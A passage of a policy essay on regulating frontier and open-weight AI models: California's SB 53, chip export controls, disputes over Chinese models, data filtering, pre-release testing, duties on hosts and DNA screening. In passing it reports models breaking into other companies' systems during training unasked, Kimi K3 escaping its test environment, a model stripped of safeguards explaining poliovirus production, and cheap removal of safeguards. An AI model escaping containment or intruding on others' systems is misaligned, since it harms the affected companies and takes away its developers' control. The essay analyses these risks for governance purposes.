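If companies apply such clauses consistently, they will safeguard each new ability only until open models have it too, which at present might take half a year. Relaxing the safeguards at that point is tolerable for software flaws if defenders have fixed most of them by then. It is more dangerous in biology, where a closed model could still provide extra help because it may be more reliable than the open one or easier for a beginner to use.

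Companies could also cite a rival's release too readily, since a close score on a public test doesn't prove that an open model is as dangerous. SB 53 provides a modest check. A large developer that materially changes its published safety plan must post the new version and its reasons within 30 days, though it can use a clause already in the plan without breaking the law. The law also lets a developer ignore the risk from information that is already public only if the information is available from a source other than an AI model, so availability from an open model alone isn't enough.

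### Risks that open followers don't cancel

Defenders of frontier-only controls can reasonably reply that misuse by the public is only one of the dangers. Companies use their most capable systems internally before release, often for months, without outside oversight. An open model that appears half a year later adds a new risk but doesn't remove the risk from that internal use.

These internal risks have become less hypothetical. By August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both acknowledged that their models had broken into other companies' systems during training, Xinhua reports. Nobody had asked the models to attack those companies. Neither a rule about what customers may do with a model nor better safeguards on Kimi or GLM would have prevented the break-ins.

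The state laws cover this period. SB 53 counts a model's escape from its developer's control as a catastrophic risk, and it requires developers to report some attempts by a model to deceive them. Large developers must also send California a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The federal framework is narrower. The executive order concentrates on hacking ability and on access before release, and it doesn't set rules for companies' internal use of models.

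Reporting duties on frontier developers have limits. The developers write their own assessments, and the public will see only anonymised summaries of incidents, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. If some level of ability makes models hard to control, open models may reach it a few months after closed ones, and thousands of people could then be running them with less care than Anthropic or OpenAI. But a frontier developer will at least have seen the problem first and had a duty to report it.

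Frontier-only controls also help preserve the lag that their other benefits depend on. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights, and the EU requires developers of models with systemic risk to secure those models. If someone stole and published the weights of a model like Mythos 5, the time the lag gives others to prepare would end that day. Preventing this takes good security at a small number of companies, which rules for frontier developers can require directly.

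## Measures that would reach open-weight models

Rules for frontier developers can give defenders some time, but they do little about a model that Moonshot or Zhipu has already published. In July 2026, days after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, senior US officials debated whether to act directly against Chinese open-weight models. They backed away from a broad ban, but their debate raised most of the options that governments have.

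### The dispute over Chinese models

Parts of the Trump administration had tried before. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* reports that in 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI developers to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. The White House considered requiring American companies that hosted Chinese models to guarantee the models' security and accept liability for any breach. Officials who didn't want regulation to hold back innovation blocked both plans. Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, suggested at the time that the United States should export open-weight models rather than ban them.

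A year later Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions the same day. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, citing the New York Times, reports that Bessent and other senior officials spent weeks discussing how far to go. They considered sanctions, a blacklist, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers.

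Nvidia and 24 other companies and organisations published their letter in defence of open weights two days after Kratsios's accusation. They argued that open models let startups and public bodies avoid paying frontier prices for every task, make suppliers compete, and keep customers from being locked in. They admitted that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They also said it was risky to depend on a few closed models, which can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect.

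Most of the signatories had money at stake. Nvidia and Dell sell hardware for running models, Microsoft rents it out, and Hugging Face hosts the models. Meta, Mistral and Reflection publish their own models.

Dario Amodei replied within days, in a post for Anthropic, that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. His main worry is that China or another authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States does and use it for military superiority or repression. That danger does not depend on whether the weights are public, and the most dangerous model might be one that China's army keeps secret.

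Amodei also worries about cyberattacks, biological attacks and models that don't do what people intend. Open-weight models may add to these risks, but stopping American businesses from using them wouldn't help, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the attackers. Amodei asked instead for tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

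The first two measures would also help Anthropic by slowing some of its cheapest rivals. David Sacks, now an outside adviser to the White House, wrote that the leading closed labs wanted the government "to eliminate their open-source competition". The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had cited national security when they pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. That report and Amodei's denial could both be true if Anthropic asked for something short of a ban. OpenAI told the newspaper that open and closed models both had a role, and that China's progress was a reason for a national framework, not a case against openness. The law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026) found Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible but thought that restricting access might favour large AI companies and wouldn't stop sophisticated attackers.

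Both sides opposed a ban and accepted targeted action against unlawful copying of closed models. They disagreed mainly about the burden of proof. The letter's signatories wanted protections to come after harm had been demonstrated, while Amodei wanted tests before release to determine whether protections were needed. Amodei has the better argument for the most dangerous abilities, because nobody can withdraw published weights once a model proves harmful.

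They also disagreed about whether attackers or defenders gain more from wide access. One hacking incident gives the signatories some support. Hugging Face used an open model to investigate a break-in after closed models refused to help. Amodei's counterexample is biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while defending against that virus would take years.

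After the outcry from industry, the administration turned to making American models more competitive, but kept up the pressure in milder forms. In a joint advisory from September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese developers of making distillation the core of their strategy, and recommended defences against it.

In November, Trump administration officials were considering whether to make American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the idea as a way to discourage their use without restrictions that could anger industry or Beijing. It wasn't clear whether the idea had much support. The government had taken no punitive action against Chinese AI companies over the dispute.

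### Where rules can take hold

Anyone can copy a file of weights, so a rule works best when it applies to a step that only a few organisations can carry out. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. Making advanced chips is a chokepoint because very few companies can do it.

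The same reasoning applies to other rules. dri.es' *Responsibility follows control* compares AI with road safety, where carmakers, drivers and bars each have duties that match the decisions they control. The table sorts the main proposals by who controls the relevant decisions.

| When it acts | Measure | Who must comply | Effect on a developer abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Chip export controls | Chipmakers and cloud companies | Slows the developer without its consent |
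| During training | Data filtering, tamper-resistant safeguards | The developer | None unless the developer or its government agrees |
| Before release | Safety tests, staged release | The developer | Some, if the developer wants access to the market |
| After release | Duties on hosts | Download sites and cloud companies | Makes the model harder to get, but only where the law applies |
| After release | Procurement and disclosure rules | Public agencies and companies that use models | Reduces custom, but doesn't prevent publication |
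| After release | Sanctions | Banks, investors and suppliers | Cuts off money and equipment |
| At any time | Software repairs, DNA screening, early access for defenders | Software makers, DNA suppliers and others | None needed |

### Before training

Chip controls affect developers whom American law can't reach directly. Amodei considers them the most direct way to stop China from overtaking the United States, and notes that they also hamper the training of models that could be misused. But by the earlier formula, doubling the leaders' advantage in compute would lengthen the lag by only about two months. An August article in Just Security argues that export controls can gain time but can no longer determine who leads in AI, because developers worldwide share and adapt open models.

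Two extra months could help defenders, but the controls slow harmless Chinese models, such as one for medical translation, as much as ones that can write exploits. They also hurt users of free Chinese models and American companies that could have sold more chips.

Governments can also control the export of weights. A US rule of January 2025 would have done this for the most capable closed models, but it exempted open-weight models and any closed model weaker than the best open one, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Restricting the export of a closed model achieves little when anyone can download a better open one. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025.

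A US licence requirement for publishing weights could stop Amazon or Meta from releasing them, but not Moonshot. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* argues that such controls would force developers to check users' identities, which would end open access. It favours case-by-case review of models instead.

Export rules can also hinder safety work. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) warn in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that regulations meant to prevent the spread of biological weapons may be increasing the risk, because they can obstruct developers who want foreign experts to help test a model. Controls can push customers away too. Lawfare reports that after the June order against Anthropic, the Japanese company Sakana advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

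### During training

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) is the fullest guide to safeguards for open weights. Zhipu (Z.ai) worked on it with the safety organisation Concordia AI. Tse, Galeev and colleagues consider data filtering one of the most durable defences available. The developer removes hazardous material, such as detailed work on dangerous pathogens, before training the model. Someone who wanted to restore the missing knowledge would have to collect that material and train the model on it.

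In the cited experiments, filtered models resisted this kind of retraining far better than models whose developers had added safeguards afterwards. Filtering didn't make the models worse at unrelated tasks. But a user can still give the model the missing documents, or connect it to a search tool that finds them. Researchers also don't know which texts produce which abilities.

That last problem is serious for hacking. Post-training, much of it on coding, made GLM-5.3 much better at building exploits, so removing texts about hacking might not have prevented this. Filtering suits biology better, because a developer can leave out specialised knowledge of pathogens without making the model worse at programming. But biologists with good reasons to study those pathogens would get a model that is weak in their field.

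Other researchers are trying to make safeguards harder to remove, ideally so hard that training a new model would be almost as easy. The results so far are disappointing. Tse and colleagues report that a little extra training has defeated leading methods, and that some techniques for making a model forget dangerous knowledge only hide it. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee put the cost of stripping GLM-5.3's safeguards at a few thousand dollars of computing.

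The problem also gets worse as models grow. Evidence cited in the framework shows that removing safeguards increases dangerous ability more in larger models. More durable safeguards would help honest users too. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research showing that people can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they adapt it to their own work, and that standard tests often miss the change.

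A newer approach is to train chosen abilities into separate modules, which the developer can leave out when it publishes the weights. The developer could then offer the complete model only to people it has vetted. Amodei describes joint research on this by Anthropic and AE Studio as promising, but Tse and colleagues say researchers have shown such separation only at small scale.

Outsiders can't add any of these measures after a model is published, so only the developer can adopt them. The United States can't order Moonshot to filter its data, but it could bar American companies from offering a model that fails a test, which would give Moonshot a commercial reason to filter the data.

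### Testing before release

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, proposes requiring every capable model, open or closed, foreign or American, to pass a government risk review, and banning models that fail. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* suggests testing whether models can help with hacking or biological weapons and whether they might escape human control. It cites the official tests of Kimi K3 as a sign that such reviews are feasible.

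Anyone can remove an open model's safeguards after it has been tested, so it is better to test the model in the condition in which an attacker would use it. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese model without its guardrails how to make poliovirus, and it answered. Tse and colleagues want developers to strip the safeguards themselves, train the model for harmful tasks, and measure what it can then do. A model that lacks the dangerous ability would pass this test, but one that is safe only because it refuses would fail. A common objection is that removable safeguards make tests of open models pointless. MacCarthy replies, correctly, that people can get around the safeguards of closed models as well, but testing without the safeguards is a better solution.

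Testers need a model's weights to properly test how well it resists tampering. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3 for eleven days before publishing the weights, which was long enough for outsiders to run ordinary tests, but they could not properly test tampering through the paid service. A rule that gave testers the weights a few weeks before publication would therefore achieve more than further tests of the service.

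Machine-learning professor David Krueger, quoted by Zhang, told Canada's House of Commons that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Passing a test is therefore only weak evidence that a model is safe, though failing one is a strong reason to hold it back.

Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. Developers can publish green-zone models with ordinary documentation, should release yellow-zone models in stages or only to approved users, and should suspend the release of red-zone models. The framework is stricter with open models than with closed ones of the same ability, because one skilled team can strip an open model's safeguards and share the modified version with people who couldn't have removed them themselves.

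The framework's example of a staged release is Zhipu's two-week delay of GLM-5.3, but the model was still easy to misuse afterward. Staging makes legitimate users wait, and a developer that restricts downloads to approved users may exclude small teams without a well-known employer.

The framework leaves out loss of control because Tse and colleagues see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. According to MacCarthy, researchers found that Kimi K3 had escaped its test environment, though it didn't intrude on anyone else's site. This shows that open models can misbehave like closed ones, but it doesn't show that openness caused the misbehavior. Openness could still make a dangerous model harder to contain, because nobody can shut down every copy once the weights are public.

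For now, Zhipu's framework binds only Zhipu. Özcan and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that when one company considers a model too dangerous to publish, another can publish a similar one after very little evaluation. Mandatory tests would solve this within a country, but in the United States they raise a constitutional problem, because courts rarely accept prior restraint, an order that stops speech before publication.

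Mark and Scher (*Governing AI R&D*, 2025) think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights, but they expect restrictions on releasing open models to count as a prior restraint. Vagle (*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech and recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections either way. A narrow rule with published standards and a quick appeal would probably have the best chance in court.

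### What a release adds

Whoever judges the test results has to decide how much risk is acceptable. The usual standard is marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what already exists. By that standard, a model adds almost no risk if another developer published an equally capable one last week, and blocking it would deprive honest users of the model for no benefit.

How much risk an open model adds depends on what counts as already available. A closed model may be just as good at writing exploits, but its developer can refuse requests and ban accounts, so an equally capable open model can still add a lot of risk. Zhang notes that people often struggle to agree on a baseline, which makes the results of such comparisons easy to misread.

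Tse and colleagues recommend the most scrutiny for open models that surpass the closed frontier and only light measures for those well below it. This spares small developers unnecessary work, but distance from the frontier is an imperfect guide to danger. GLM-5.3 was about half a year behind the frontier in hacking, yet it could build complete exploits. If closed models improve quickly, an open model could be far behind them and still be very dangerous.

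Small increases in risk can also add up. Suppose a rule allows any release that raises the risk by no more than 10%, and nine developers in turn publish models that each raise it by 8%. Every release complies, but together they roughly double the risk, since 1.08⁹ is about 2.

One remedy is to also compare the risk after each release with the risk on a fixed date. If the limit is a 30% increase in a year and each model raises the risk by 8%, the first three models pass (1.08³ is 1.26) and the fourth doesn't (1.08⁴ is 1.36). The fourth developer could fairly complain that its model adds no more risk than the others did. The limit would also achieve little if a developer in another country published a similar model.

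The baseline can fall too, as people repair software or improve their defences. In the framework, the acceptable level of ability depends partly on how well society can absorb the harm, so a model might be too dangerous to publish today and acceptable a year later. This is a good argument for delaying a release instead of banning it, provided somebody uses the time to strengthen defences.

### After release

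Once the weights are public, governments can still regulate the companies that distribute and run them. MacCarthy argues that people mostly get open models from sites such as Hugging Face or run them on rented servers, and that American law can reach the companies providing these services. In MacCarthy's view, banning a dangerous model would push it underground, where ordinary customers wouldn't want to look for it. The AI reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, objects that weights spread around the world within minutes, so a ban would stop only legitimate users.

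Who is right depends partly on the size of the model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, far too many for a personal computer, so most people who want to misuse it would have to rent machines. If cloud companies had to check customers who rent enough hardware to run a model that large, the checks would catch or deter some misusers. They would not affect a small model that runs on a laptop, and an attacker could also rent from a host in another country.

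Hosts could also search for altered copies of dangerous models. Developers can help by embedding a fingerprint in the weights, but Tse and colleagues warn that people can defeat the known techniques with some effort. Licence terms are even less reliable, because they often disappear when someone uploads a modified version.

Honest customers would face identity checks and lose some privacy. Full liability for hosts, which the White House considered in 2025, would probably burden those customers more. Hosts can't prove that a model has no hidden flaws, so many of them would stop offering Chinese models.

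Procurement and disclosure rules address a different worry, that American organisations will depend on Chinese models or run ones with hidden flaws. The House committees compare this with the use of Huawei's telephone equipment, which Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace. They think models would be harder to trace than the equipment, because a company can adapt a model, rename it, and sell it inside another product.

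Even the government has had trouble keeping track of which models it uses. Reuters reported in September that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service but says it runs its few Chinese models only through approved American providers. A disclosure rule would put Airbnb on the same list as a company that sends customer data to China, unless it also required companies to say where they run the model. The rule would cost little to administer, but it wouldn't stop any attackers.

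Sanctions target the developer itself. Zhipu is already under the mildest kind, the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to it, but it still trained GLM-5.3 and released the weights. Financial sanctions could hurt more. Moonshot wants to raise billions of dollars on the Hong Kong stock exchange with help from Western banks, and losing that money would make its next model harder to fund. But sanctions wouldn't remove models that are already public, and a developer with less foreign money might depend more on the Chinese state.

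### Preparing society

Some measures work no matter who trained the model or where. Repairing a flaw in a browser protects its users against attacks by Kimi, GLM and human hackers. These measures also barely affect legitimate AI users, because they don't restrict access to any model. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that participants in the American debate overrate chip controls and give too little attention to the places where AI connects to other systems, such as cloud services, identity systems and security tools.

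Project Glasswing is the best evidence that preparation can work for software, though finding flaws is easier than fixing them. Small organisations often lack the staff to install patches, so funding hospitals and local utilities may do more good than building another scanning tool.

Giving defenders early access requires a way to verify who they are. If closed developers verified security teams in advance and relaxed some safeguards for them, defenders would depend less on open models. But open models would still be the better tool for organisations that can't send sensitive data to an outside company.

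In biology, the most promising place to block misuse is the step from information to physical material. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and check the customer if something matches. This can stop someone who has good instructions from an AI model but can't make the DNA themselves, though researchers might wait a little longer for some orders. But a refused customer can try another supplier, so nearly all suppliers, in every country, need to run these checks.

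Other biological defences take longer. Amodei expects protection against a new pandemic virus to take several years, even at the pace of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid-19 vaccines. Work on detection and vaccines therefore has to start well before any model, open or closed, has the dangerous ability.

### Prospects for agreement with China

Chinese companies publish the strongest open models, so no testing system can cover the open frontier without including them. Amodei accepts that effective tests would have to be global and include China. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons may be possible, because a pandemic would threaten China too.

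China already requires developers to submit a model to the Cyberspace Administration of China, and to show that it meets the rules on content, before offering it to the Chinese public. Özcan and colleagues observed that China's rules mostly covered content, intellectual property and users' rights, and covered dangerous abilities less. But China could add tests for hacking and biology to its existing review more easily than a government that has to set up a review from scratch.

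Some Chinese organizations also appear concerned about open weights in particular. China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, TC260, recommends that developers and open-source communities agree on shared rules, warn users about risks and specify prohibited uses. Zhipu endorsed a framework under which it should suspend the release of a model that crosses a red line. Both are recommendations, not laws, and Zhipu would decide for itself whether its model had crossed the line.

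Beijing could also act alone. Lawfare's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* noted in July that the American and Chinese governments had both signalled plans to rein in open models. If China withheld its most advanced models from foreign users, as it has considered, it would keep future Chinese models from spreading far more effectively than any American ban could. But China would be acting for its own reasons, and it might exempt the models it found useful to spread.

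MacCarthy recommends that the United States and China start with a narrow, technical subject on which both countries' interests are clear, as they have done in police work against online scam centres. He also thinks the United States should make access to its market depend on safety tests, to give China a reason to join. Chinese developers used to earn almost nothing from American users of their open models, so this pressure would have had little effect. It would have more now that Moonshot is negotiating a share of revenue with American cloud companies.

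The other American measures make agreement harder, because a government that faces chip controls and the threat of sanctions has reason to suspect that safety tests are another way to hold its companies back. The Just Security article on regulating Chinese models therefore suggests a neutral international body whose results both governments would accept. Even with such a body, developers would have to hand over unpublished weights, which are commercially valuable until release.

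An agreement about publication would at least be easy to monitor. Neither country can readily see what the other is training in secret, but everyone can see when a company publishes a model, and anyone with the hardware can test it. Each side would quickly learn of a serious violation, though by then the model would be public for good.
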